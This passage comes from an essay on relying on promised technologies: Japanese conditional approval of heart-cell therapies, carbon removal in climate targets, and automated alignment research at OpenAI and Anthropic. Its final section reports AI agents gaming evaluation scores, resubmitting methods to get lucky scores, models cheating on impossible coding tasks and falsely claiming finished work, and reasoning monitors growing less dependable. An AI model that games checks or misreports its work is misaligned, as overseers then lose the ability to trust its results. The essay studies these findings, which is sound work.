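Sleeboom-Faulkner sees the reforms as part of a competition between countries to attract research and investment through regulation. Suppose a company needs three years to run a small trial and another five to run a large one. If a country lets it start selling after the small trial, the company gains five extra years of income. Other governments may then fear losing the industry and relax their own rules, even if none of them would have done so alone. Joly found the same argument about rivals in nanotechnology, where it concerned research budgets rather than safety and evidence.

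Within a few months of the reform, Athersys and Cytori from the United States and Mesoblast from Australia had shown an interest in Japan. Patients can also cross borders to find lighter rules, as the death in 2010 showed.

Still, Japanese approval is worth less to a company if other regulators don't accept it. By March 2024, more than eight years after its conditional approval, HeartSheet had no approval outside Japan. The government also tightened its pricing rules despite the industry's warning, so competition has not always loosened Japan's rules. The interest of a few companies doesn't show whether other countries have lowered their standards because of Japan.

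### Who should pay to test a promise?

Critics argue that conditional approval makes patients and insurers pay for research that companies should fund themselves. Volunteers in an ordinary trial know they are in an experiment, but a patient who hears that the ministry has approved a treatment may reasonably assume that it works. HeartSheet patients had muscle removed and their chests opened for a product that failed its test. Insurers are worse off than investors who buy promissory value in a biotech company, because insurers pay in advance but get no share of the profits if the product succeeds.

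Defenders answer that there is no other practical way to get evidence about rare or severe conditions. ReHeart is for people whom drugs and ordinary surgery have not helped enough, and whose remaining options are often a transplant or a mechanical pump. There are few such patients, and a small company can't easily pay for a long trial without sales. Even with an approved product, Terumo needed eight years to collect its data. Defenders can also point out that the system eventually refused HeartSheet, even though Terumo offered five reasons for thinking it worked.

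The refusal is good evidence that Japan enforces the deadline, but weaker evidence that it had no better way to test the product. Terumo calculated that 49 patients in each group would be enough to detect the benefit it expected. It eventually enrolled 171 people, treated and untreated, but they were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so statisticians had to correct for a ten-year difference in age. A randomized trial of 98 patients would have given a clearer answer with fewer people, although some patients would have refused to take part and the trial could still have missed a small benefit.

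Cuorips says a randomised trial of ReHeart would be unethical because the treatment involves opening the chest. That is a serious objection to sham surgery, but the control patients could continue their usual treatment instead. Their symptom ratings would remain unreliable because they would know they had not received the sheets, but the trial could still show whether ReHeart prevents deaths.

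## Carbon removal: a future technology inside climate targets

Japan let companies sell treatments that had not yet been shown to work. Governments have also relied on unproven technology in climate policy. They expect carbon dioxide to be removed from the air later this century, and this affects how much they think the world can emit now.

Carbon removal means capturing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere and storing it for a long time. Planting forests is the established method. A newer one is bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), in which a power station burns plants that absorbed carbon dioxide as they grew, then captures the gas and pumps it underground. In direct air capture, machines extract the gas from ordinary air. Emissions are net negative when the world removes more carbon dioxide than it emits.

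### Why a cost model postpones cuts

Researchers explore climate policy with integrated assessment models, computer programs that represent energy, land use, the economy and the climate together. They typically enter a temperature limit, and the program calculates the cheapest way to stay within it. Because warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide emitted over time, the limit works like a budget for emissions. In most models, emitting a tonne less now and removing a tonne later count equally toward staying within that budget.

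Later removal looks cheap because economists discount future costs. Suppose avoiding a tonne of emissions today costs $100 and removing a tonne in 50 years will cost $300. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the future $300 counts as $26 today (300 ÷ 1.05⁵⁰), so the program selects later removal. At a rate of 1 per cent it counts as $182, and cutting emissions now is cheaper.

In *Confronting mitigation deterrence in low-carbon scenarios*, Grant, Hawkes and colleagues (2021) ran one such model with and without carbon removal, with warming limited to about 1.75°C. The table shows the cheapest level of carbon dioxide emissions in 2030, in billions of tonnes (gigatonnes, Gt).

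| Discount rate | Removal available later | No removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.1 | 10.7 |
| 3% | 24.2 | 11.4 |
| 5% | 28.6 | 12.1 |

At the 5 per cent rate, the prospect of removal more than doubles emissions in 2030. Removal also cuts the cost of meeting the limit over the century from 3 per cent of world income to about 1 per cent. Without it, the cost peaks at 5 to 6 per cent in the mid-2030s. If removal works, relying on it could spare people hardship.

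But these runs assume that removal is certain to work. When Grant and colleagues gave it a 20 per cent chance of failing, the best level of emissions in 2030 fell from 28.6 Gt to about 12 Gt, almost the same as with no removal. If the world cuts slowly and removal then fails, the model has no way to meet the limit, so even a small risk of failure calls for fast cuts. This result depends on treating the limit as unbreakable, which governments don't do. With a 2°C limit there is more room to recover, and the same risk can justify an extra cut of as little as 3 Gt. Still, ignoring the risk makes waiting look better than it is, and it would do the same for AI developers who put off safety work because they expected better tools.

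### From the model to the target

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, collects these pathways and reports what they have in common. For example, it concluded that the world must reach net-zero carbon dioxide emissions in the early 2050s to limit warming to 1.5°C with little overshoot. According to *Separating CO2 emission from removal targets comes with limited cost impacts*, 148 countries, which together produce 88 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions, had net-zero targets by April 2024.

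"Net" means emissions minus removal, so a country with a net-zero target will need removal unless it stops emitting entirely. But most governments have not said clearly how much removal they plan to use. Edwards, Geden and colleagues (2026) report in *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* that only about a third of countries mention the newer methods in their mid-century plans. A technology can therefore become part of a target without any government promising to build it.

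Suppose, using invented round numbers, that the world emits 40 Gt a year in 2025, must add no more than 800 Gt in total by 2100, and reduces its emissions in a straight line. One plan uses no removal. The other relies on removing 8 Gt a year from 2050 to 2100, or 400 Gt in total.

| | Plan without removal | Plan with removal |
|---|---|---|
| Total the world can emit | 800 Gt | 1,200 Gt |
| Emissions in 2035 | 30 Gt | 33 Gt |
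| Emissions in 2050 | 15 Gt | 23 Gt |
| Emitted between 2025 and 2050 | 688 Gt | 792 Gt |
| Year emissions reach zero | 2065 | 2085 |

In 2035 the two plans differ by only about 3 Gt a year, so hardly anyone would notice that one depends on an unproven technology. Under the plan with removal, the world has used 792 Gt of its 800 Gt budget by 2050 and is still emitting 23 Gt a year. If removal doesn't arrive and countries keep to their schedule, they exceed the budget by 400 Gt. If they notice the failure at once and cut emissions to zero within ten years, which would be extremely fast, they still exceed it by 108 Gt.

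Grant and colleagues modelled a similar failure in which planners always expect removal to arrive within ten years and it never does. Emissions exceeded the budget by more than 400 Gt, which added about 0.3°C of warming. They also modelled the opposite mistake, in which countries cut emissions as if removal would never arrive, and then it does. When those countries kept cutting after removal arrived, they removed an extra 825 Gt and warming in 2100 was only about 1.2°C.

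### What the scenarios assumed and what exists

The IPCC's scenarios relied heavily on removal. *Betting on negative emissions* (Fuss, Canadell and colleagues, 2014) examined 116 scenarios from the IPCC's fifth assessment that were consistent with keeping warming below 2°C. In 101 of them, the world had net negative emissions in the second half of the century. In some, BECCS removed 1,000 Gt or more by 2100. When the paper was published, the remaining carbon budget was no more than 1,200 Gt.

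The climate scientist Kevin Anderson made a similar count in 2015, which Skeptical Science describes in *The Road to Two Degrees, Part One*. Of 400 scenarios with at least an even chance of staying within 2°C, 344 assumed large-scale negative emissions technologies. In the other 56, global emissions peaked in 2010, which had not happened. Scenarios for the stricter 1.5°C limit also relied on removal. Fuss and other colleagues (2018) reported that in a later set, BECCS removed a median of about 15 Gt a year by 2100, with a range of 3 to 31 Gt.

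People now remove about 2.2 Gt of carbon dioxide a year, equal to 5 per cent of gross CO2 emissions, but nearly all of this comes from forests and other long-established methods. BECCS, direct air capture and the other new methods together removed 0.002 Gt in 2025. In the 2°C scenarios that Fuss and colleagues studied in 2014, BECCS alone removes 2 to 10 Gt a year by 2050, 1,000 to 5,000 times as much as all the new methods removed in 2025.

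New methods have been growing by about 40 per cent a year. If that continued until 2050, they would remove about 9 Gt a year, more than the 3.5 Gt in the middle of the most ambitious scenarios that Edwards and colleagues collected. The small starting point therefore doesn't prove that removal will fail, although few technologies grow so fast for 25 years. But the same scenarios have the new methods removing 0.07 Gt in 2030, and to reach that, the amount they remove would have to double every year until then. Projects already operating or under construction would provide 0.008 Gt, and companies have recently built only about a fifth of the capacity they planned.

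The market also depends on very few buyers. Microsoft has bought 82 per cent of the credits for new kinds of removal, and it recently changed the pace of its purchases. Edwards and colleagues call for policies that create strong expectations of demand, since companies won't build plants if they expect no customers. Belief in carbon removal may therefore make the technology more likely to succeed. But if the same belief leads governments to cut emissions more slowly, it may also make them less likely to meet the temperature target.

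### Thirty years of targets and promised technologies

Climate policy relied on other future technologies before carbon removal. *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* (McLaren and Markusson, 2020) divides the history since 1992 into five phases and pairs the usual way of expressing the target in each phase with the technologies that people expected to meet it.

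| Climate summit | Form of the target | Promised technologies | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Stable greenhouse gas levels | Nuclear power, energy efficiency, forests | Britain's nuclear revival produced one more plant |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Percentage cuts by a set date | Efficiency, cleaner fuels, carbon capture at power stations | Fuel switching spread, but carbon capture hardly left the laboratory |
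| Copenhagen, 2009 | Concentration in the air | Carbon capture on fossil fuels, with BECCS entering the models | Very few plants, despite subsidies |
| Durban, 2011, and Doha, 2012 | A total carbon budget | Negative emissions, mainly BECCS | BECCS stayed negligible |
| Paris, 2015 | Degrees of warming | BECCS and other removal, such as direct air capture | New methods removed 0.002 Gt in 2025 |

Their evidence comes from the history of climate negotiations, the models of each period and national policies, mostly British ones. They argue that targets, models and promises shaped one another. Once researchers could calculate a total carbon budget, for example, it made sense to ask what would happen if people later removed some carbon from the atmosphere. BECCS was also easier to model than other kinds of removal, which helped it become the standard choice. In their view, a technology's place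 in the models depended more on how well it could be modelled and how well it fitted existing policy than on how much it could do for the climate.

They also describe a process much like van Lente's promise-requirement cycle. Modellers first include each technology as an option that would make a target cheaper to meet. Governments then delay other measures, emissions stay high, and the target becomes impossible to meet without the technology. By then modellers have little choice but to keep it, even if engineers have built almost none of it.

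Carbon capture provides the most direct evidence that a promise affected a decision, in this case one that added emissions. McLaren and Markusson write that the promise of "CCS-readiness", meaning that capture equipment could be added to a power station later, helped companies keep building fossil-fuel plants. To measure the effect, researchers would still have to estimate how many of those plants companies would have built anyway.

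The rest of the history shows the order of events more clearly than it shows what caused them. McLaren and Markusson say that the elements are "not tightly correlated" and that the forms of target overlapped. They chose the phases afterwards and had no comparison country in which politicians heard fewer promises. Reluctance to cut emissions also came before most of the technologies. They note that President Bush said at Rio in 1992 that the American way of life was not up for negotiation. Politicians who thought this way might have delayed cuts even without carbon capture.

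They also mention renewable energy only in passing, although Edwards and colleagues count solar panels among the fastest-growing climate technologies. A promise that attracts money to solar panels can speed up emission cuts. A history made up mainly of disappointing technologies can show that promises sometimes accompany delay, but not that they usually cause it.

McLaren and Markusson predicted that modellers would probably soon have to include solar radiation management (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) because carbon budgets for 1.5°C were running out. In the 2026 scenarios, temperatures still come back down through deeper emissions cuts and more carbon removal. But these scenarios were designed to study removal, so they are a weak test of the prediction.

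### Did the promise delay the cuts?

Critics use the term "mitigation deterrence" when considering or introducing another response to climate change reduces or delays emission cuts. In *Is Carbon Removal Delaying Emission Reductions?*, Carton, Hougaard and colleagues (2023) review the disagreement over this effect and find that researchers commonly recognise it in models, but some think the real-world risk is overstated or lacks evidence.

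The critics accept that carbon removal is needed. Markusson and McLaren write that there is little or no hope of reaching net-zero targets without a significant amount of it. Farming and aviation, for example, will probably keep producing some emissions that are very hard to eliminate. The disagreement is about whether expecting removal leads governments and companies to make fewer of the cuts they could make now.

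Modellers answer that the world needs removal on top of cuts. In the most ambitious scenarios that Edwards and colleagues assessed, emission cuts provide a median of 84 per cent of the effort needed to reach net zero, and removal 16 per cent. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the models mostly replace cuts with removal. But the calculation only covers the years up to net zero, around 2050, and removal keeps growing afterwards, from about 9 Gt a year in 2050 to 15 Gt in 2100. All the scenarios that meet the Paris goal exceed 1.5°C in the early 2030s and need removal to help bring the temperature back down.

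They also reply that a scenario shows what could happen under stated assumptions and is not a prediction or a plan, so a government that reads it as permission to wait has misread it. Yet Edwards and colleagues also use their scenarios as a benchmark for what governments ought to do. They compare countries' pledges, which add up to 3.6 Gt of removal a year in 2050, with the 8.8 Gt in the middle scenario, and call the 5.2 Gt difference a "gap" that governments need to close. They acknowledge that choosing the benchmark involves value judgements.

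Delay can also increase reliance on carbon removal. Edwards and colleagues compared ambitious emissions cuts that begin immediately with the same effort begun ten years later. The delay raised total removal between 2023 and 2100 from 841 to 1,005 Gt, and the time above 1.5°C from 55 to 68 years. If governments are slow for unrelated reasons, modellers will need to include more removal to meet the same limit. Scenarios with a lot of removal would then appear alongside weak policy even if they had not caused any delay.

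In *Carbon removal and the empirics of climate delay* (2024), Markusson, Buck and colleagues introduce several European case studies of how particular people use the promise of carbon removal. In Denmark, officials and businesses gave a large role in climate policy to biochar, a charcoal that stores carbon in soil, which helped to justify continuing intensive livestock farming. Petrochemical companies described direct air capture as a future source of carbon for plastics, which made it easier to avoid planning for lower production. In a forestry study, more accurate measurements produced more carbon credits even though the trees stored no more carbon, and buyers could use the credits to justify emissions elsewhere.

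These cases show plausible ways for a promise to reduce pressure for emissions cuts, even if nobody involved intends a delay. Markusson and colleagues argue that deterrence is too bound up with wider economic interests to isolate as evidence. That may be true, but it also makes the claim of deterrence hard to refute. Danish farmers had reasons to resist change before anyone suggested biochar. Researchers could test the claim by comparing similar industries in which only some companies expected to use carbon removal, or by examining whether companies revised their planned cuts after a removal project failed.

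No one has a reliable estimate of how much delay the promise has caused. McLaren (2020), in *Quantifying the Potential Scale of Mitigation Deterrence*, calculated how many tonnes of emissions could be at risk, but deliberately used plausible worst cases because a decision to wait is hard to undo. Such figures are useful for deciding how careful to be, but they don't measure past delay.

### Separate targets for cuts and removal

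Governments can guard against deterrence without knowing how common it is, by setting separate targets for emissions cuts and carbon removal. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes a year and promises to reach net emissions of 10 million. It could cut emissions to 40 million and plan to remove 30 million. If the removal fails, it still emits 40 million. If the law instead requires it to cut emissions to 20 million and, separately, to remove 10 million, the same failure leaves it emitting 20 million.

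European Union rules partly allow the first approach, because countries can use removal by forests and land to make up for some emissions from transport and other sectors. Ampah, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling carbon removal without delaying emission reductions*, argue that separate requirements could prevent deterrence while helping the removal industry to grow. The main economic objection to separate targets is that a single net target lets countries choose the cheapest mix of cuts and removal, but *Separating CO2 emission from removal targets comes with limited cost impacts* found that the extra cost was small. Separate targets also make failure easier to notice, since a country that misses its target for cuts can't hide this behind removal it expects to carry out decades later.

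## Automated alignment research: OpenAI's pledge of 2023 and the experiments of 2026

Some AI developers rely on automated alignment research much as climate plans rely on carbon removal. In 2023 OpenAI promised that within four years it would use such research to align AI much smarter than people. It disbanded the team responsible within a year, but by 2026 AI systems were doing some alignment research and outscoring experienced researchers on problems with a clear measure of success.

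### A minimal product for alignment

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, set out the plan in 2022. He proposed a minimal viable product for alignment, borrowing the business term for the simplest version of a product that does its job. This would be an AI system just capable and aligned enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. He thought people might never find a complete solution on their own, and that with such a system they wouldn't have to. It could also ease a shortage of researchers, because a company could buy more alignment research by paying for more computing power.

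The plan depends on alignment research being easier for people to judge than to produce. In a 2023 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Leike said this was true of many tasks, including alignment research. It may well be true of a single idea, but sorting through many ideas is harder. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are good, and reviewers recognise 9 of those 10. If they also approve 5 per cent of the bad ideas, they end up with 9 good ideas and about 50 bad ones. For nine in ten of the approved ideas to be good, reviewers could approve only about one in a thousand of the bad ideas.

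OpenAI adopted the plan that August. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which Leike wrote with two colleagues, described three kinds of work: training AI systems with human feedback, training them to help people evaluate other systems, and training them to do alignment research. It acknowledged that AI systems that help with evaluation might amplify their own subtle biases, and that a system capable enough to help with alignment might already be too dangerous to use unless someone had aligned it first, in which case the plan would offer little help. Leike also conceded that such a system might speed up AI development more than alignment, because the two kinds of research involve much the same daily work.

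### What OpenAI promised in July 2023

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist. The team's goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work and align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The company aimed to solve "the core technical challenges" within four years, by July 2027. Over the same period, it would devote to the problem 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured.

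The team planned to align the first automated researcher by using AI systems to help judge work that people find hard to judge. It would also search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the models, and deliberately train some misaligned models to check that its methods caught them.

According to a footnote, a solution had to come with evidence and arguments that convinced researchers in machine learning and AI safety that OpenAI had solved the problem. Few of the promises in earlier sections came with a test of success. But this test measures agreement among experts, who can agree on something false.

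The 20 per cent pledge was less exact than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so its share of the company's total would shrink as OpenAI bought more. If a company has 100,000 chips when it makes such a pledge and 500,000 a few years later, the promised 20,000 chips are 4 per cent of the later total. OpenAI also promised the computing power to the alignment problem rather than to the team, and expected "many teams to contribute", which left room to count work done elsewhere in the company.

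### The end of the team

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. Six anonymous sources who knew the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team had never received anything close to 20 per cent. They said it got a much smaller share in the company's quarterly budgets and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power.

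Most of the sources said that the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. But one said the team had been short from the beginning. A shortage from the start would suggest that OpenAI had never made firm arrangements to keep its promise, whereas a later one could have resulted from a feud.

One source told Kahn that nobody had defined how to count the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent at first with most of it in the final year. According to Tech Brew's later summary of a *New Yorker* report, the team received about 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware. If most of the 20 per cent was due in the final year, a first year at that level would not have broken the pledge. But OpenAI closed the team with more than three years to go, so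 even then it kept the pledge only if other teams received the rest. The company could have settled the question with its own figures, but it did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

According to Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted safety work to follow closely from tests of each new model. One argument for the move is that researchers who work alongside a model's developers may find its faults sooner. But OpenAI had promised computing power to prepare for superintelligence, which is a different project from testing the next model.

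In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. Leike later moved to Anthropic, a rival company, where the research continued. Fortune (2024) lists Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who worked on the experiments, among the others who left OpenAI, and he also later did research at Anthropic. In 2026 Anthropic gave AI systems the problem from those experiments.

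### Nine copies of Claude and one problem

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a study that Jiaxin Wen and colleagues published in April. The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model is trained on a weaker model's examples of good answers. The weak model represents people, and the strong one represents future systems that surpass them. If the strong model merely copies the weak one, mistakes included, it will perform no better. Researchers hope that it will instead learn the task the examples were meant to illustrate and do it better than the weak model.

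The score is the "performance gap recovered":

(strong model's result after weak teaching − teacher's result) ÷ (strong model's best possible result − teacher's result)

If the teacher answers 60 per cent of questions correctly and the strong model could reach 80 per cent with perfect teaching, a strong model that reaches 70 per cent has recovered half the gap and scores 0.5.

Two Anthropic researchers first spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, then continued the work for five more days. Each had a place to run experiments, a forum for sharing results, and a server that returned a score for every idea. After 800 combined hours, they reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

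The agents had far more time than the researchers, who would have worked a total of 112 hours at eight hours a day and might also have improved if given 800. But at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in its next study, 112 hours of work would have cost $16,800, nearly as much as the agents did. The agents therefore scored about four times as high for similar money.

The agents' best method also worked on tasks they had not used to develop it. It scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still twice the human baseline. Their second-best method scored 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, and found no statistically significant improvement. This test covered only one method and used a simple scoring system, so it is weak evidence that such methods can't carry over. But Anthropic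 also observed that the agents tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were given, which would lead to this result.

Some agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, one had the strong model ignore the teacher and choose the most common answer, which was usually right. In coding, where the task was to predict whether programs worked, another agent ran them. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. It also acknowledged that it had chosen a problem unusually well suited to automation, because a single number measured success.

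When all nine agents began from the same starting point, they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress than when their starting points varied, though they still scored almost three times as high as the researchers.

### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic's second study was closer to the everyday work of correcting a model's behavior. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten known failures to reduce. These were sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception (stating something false despite having the correct information), jailbreaks (complying with a disguised harmful request), hallucination, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data), power seeking, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

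For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked as agents in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. After another AI model approved its code, the agent trained a small model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents used the scores to choose what to try next. They were not allowed to copy answers from a more capable model.

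The score was the share of "safety headroom closed", meaning how far a method moved the model from its starting point towards a perfect result. For one benchmark, or standard test, it is

(new score − starting score) ÷ (1 − starting score)

A model that improves from 0.5 to 0.7 has closed 40 per cent of its headroom (0.2 ÷ 0.5). Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the study combined their shares of headroom closed with a geometric mean. For example, shares of 40, 25 and 10 per cent give about 22 per cent, the cube root of 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.1. If one benchmark doesn't improve, the mean is zero, so an agent can't succeed by improving one benchmark and neglecting the others.

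For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Models trained with the methods chosen for further testing did better than the untrained model in nearly all of the longer conversations in which an AI auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour. These methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, but they did not remove the failures. In two runs on sycophancy with the full set of tools, the agents closed 23 and 29 per cent of the headroom.

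The study compared the agents with 28 researchers who had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each could spend up to eight hours on an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of work on average. But the researchers had to hand in their ideas without trying them, while the agents could test and revise theirs. The agents' result was also the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it is likely to be partly luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They see it as support for dividing the work, with people choosing the benchmarks, agents searching for methods and people refining what the agents find.

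More surprisingly, agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. On problems like these, experienced researchers may have little to add once they have decided what to measure.

The last experiment came closest to the promise that AI will align its successors. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples and reached 65 per cent on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full training. This is impressive for so little data. But Sonnet 5 was working to improve its score on that same kind of audit, so the 65 per cent may overstate its success. The early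 version had also already received some training relevant to alignment.

### What the agents could not do

According to Chen and colleagues, the main limit is that the agents need something to measure. If a failure is new, or too rare in present models for anyone to have built a benchmark, the agents "have nothing to hill-climb against". Some dangerous failures may also appear only during tasks that last for days. An agent that must wait a week for each result can try very few ideas, compared with hundreds if each test takes half an hour. Alignment research could then fall behind the development of new abilities, where results often come faster.

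The measurements were imperfect too. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly because an agent had resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 is among the reported results, but Chen and colleagues warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

A blog version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), has a bolder title than the paper, which limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures. Brown found a similar difference between press releases and journal articles about medical research. But the blog version also reports, in an appendix, that the trained models became worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The study's check for lost abilities did not reject these methods, because with only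 200 test prompts it could reliably detect only a fall of more than about 11 to 13 points.

### Research that nobody can mark

Developers will eventually have to decide whether a new model is safe enough to use, and no benchmark can settle that. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research could lead developers to the wrong answer. All four authors work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body. They set aside the risk that a model with hidden aims might deliberately sabotage alignment research, and argue that the plan could fail without any ill intent.

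They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which have no clear standard of success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. Most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't write down a rule for it. The trouble comes from "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", in which people's judgement is systematically wrong. For example, a researcher may have to decide how much a laboratory honesty test reveals about a model's behaviour once millions of people use it. If she is usually too optimistic, agents trained on her approval will learn to be too optimistic as well, and she won't notice.

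Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI system's errors to be harder to catch. Training rewards work that looks right to reviewers, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. An agent might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. People will have more research to review and less time for each piece, and later work may rest on arguments they can't follow.

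Even if each study is sound, people can combine the results wrongly. Suppose developers initially think a new model is as likely to be unsafe as safe, and they run ten studies on it. A safe model would pass them all, and an unsafe one would have a 50 per cent chance of passing each. If the studies are independent, an unsafe model would pass all ten about once in a thousand times, so after ten passes the chance that the model is unsafe is about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that all ten studies rely on one assumption about how models work, which has a 10 per cent chance of being false, and that every model passes if it is false. After ten passes, the chance that the model is unsafe is then about 9 per cent. Another ten studies that rely on the same assumption would hardly reduce it.

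Copies of one AI system share their training and their blind spots, so their studies may well share mistakes. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such mistakes, but alignment developers might discover them only after releasing a dangerous model. OpenAI's 2023 test has the same weakness, since a large body of flawed research could convince the experts whose agreement was supposed to show success.

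Bowkis and colleagues propose a mechanism and offer some early signs of it, but they do not measure how often this would happen. They report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of a set of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, falsely said it had finished a task in 29 per cent of samples. These tests were designed to tempt the models, and people can still catch many such errors fairly easily. Their argument is about later systems whose errors people could not catch.

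### Starting with work that people can check

In a 2025 essay on whether people can safely automate alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates experimental work, which researchers can check much as they check other science, from conceptual work, such as arguing about how a far more capable system would behave. He suggests automating the experimental work first, then using the results to improve how people train and supervise AI systems for the conceptual work. With this order, developers would not have to trust an AI system's judgement on the hardest questions from the start.

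Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision for a similar reason. If agents found a method that worked across many subjects, researchers could use it to train other agents for tasks that people can't mark reliably. The two studies show that agents can do experiments with a clear score. Using the results to train agents for tasks without one depends on methods carrying over to new tasks and larger models, which is where the April results were weakest.

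Bowkis and colleagues reply that checkable work is full of small judgements. An agent that tests a model has to decide which behaviour to look for, which situations to create and how to describe what it found. People would have to check those choices as well as the final score. This seems right, but at the early stage people still decide what the results mean for safety, so they would have to miss an agent's wrong choice before it did much harm.

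Leike was more confident. In *Alignment is not solved*, a post he wrote at Anthropic after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, he argued that the problem increasingly looks solvable. Anthropic's automated audits had found less misalignment in each new model over six months, and one kind of bad behaviour had fallen to almost nothing after the company added some fairly simple training data. He also thought that people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves, but only have to build a system that they can trust and that is as good at alignment research as they are. People could still read and understand that system's work, because it would be in their own field.

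He admitted that Anthropic had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite spending much of 2025 on them. He proposed working around them. For instance, agents could try many ideas without knowing which were promising, then repeat the most interesting experiments many times. Repetition reduces the risk of a lucky result but doesn't catch an error that every copy of the model shares. A commenter on the post made much the same objection, pointing out that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. Using models from several companies might help, although models trained on similar data could still share faults.

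Later evidence makes one of Leike's assumptions less secure. OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring its models by reading the reasoning they write out as they work. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) reports that this method is becoming less dependable, partly because newer models can do more without writing anything out. Jakub Pachocki succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist and strongly supports automated alignment research, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty. He hopes that researchers can improve the method or combine it with monitoring models' internal activity.

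Experiments could test some of this dispute. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents research problems that people have already solved, but too recently for the answers to be in the agents' training data. Another option is to test whether AI assistance helps non-experts correctly judge tasks that only experts can mark unaided. If it did, Leike and Carlsmith would have a much stronger case.

### The dates for an automated researcher

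OpenAI now has target dates for automating AI research in general, including alignment research. On a livestream in October 2025, Altman called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took the second goal to mean a system that could carry out whole research projects on its own.

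OpenAI declared on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first goal (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By then, the company's research staff were using about three working days of agents' effort for every day of their own. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

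This is a reasonable description of an intern, since interns also need help, but it doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed or how much help it may have. The published success rates come from an AI classifier and leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Leaving them out is sensible if the aim is to avoid guessing, but the tasks people find hardest to judge, which matter most for alignment, are then likely to be excluded. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what the agents did.

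Some of the claims became stronger as others repeated them. OpenAI wrote that fewer people were attending several teams' sessions for helping colleagues with technical problems, and that one team had stopped holding them, but Fortune (2026) reported that several teams had stopped.

The goal for 2028 has changed more than once. In June 2026 OpenAI expected AI systems to do "a significant fraction" of its research by March 2028, alongside its own researchers. The Decoder described this as backing away from full autonomy. In September the company again spoke of "an automated AI researcher" by that date, but now under human supervision. The revised promise came with a new condition, as often happens in van Lente's promise-requirement cycle. Human supervision may be wiser than full autonomy, but it also makes the goal easier to meet.

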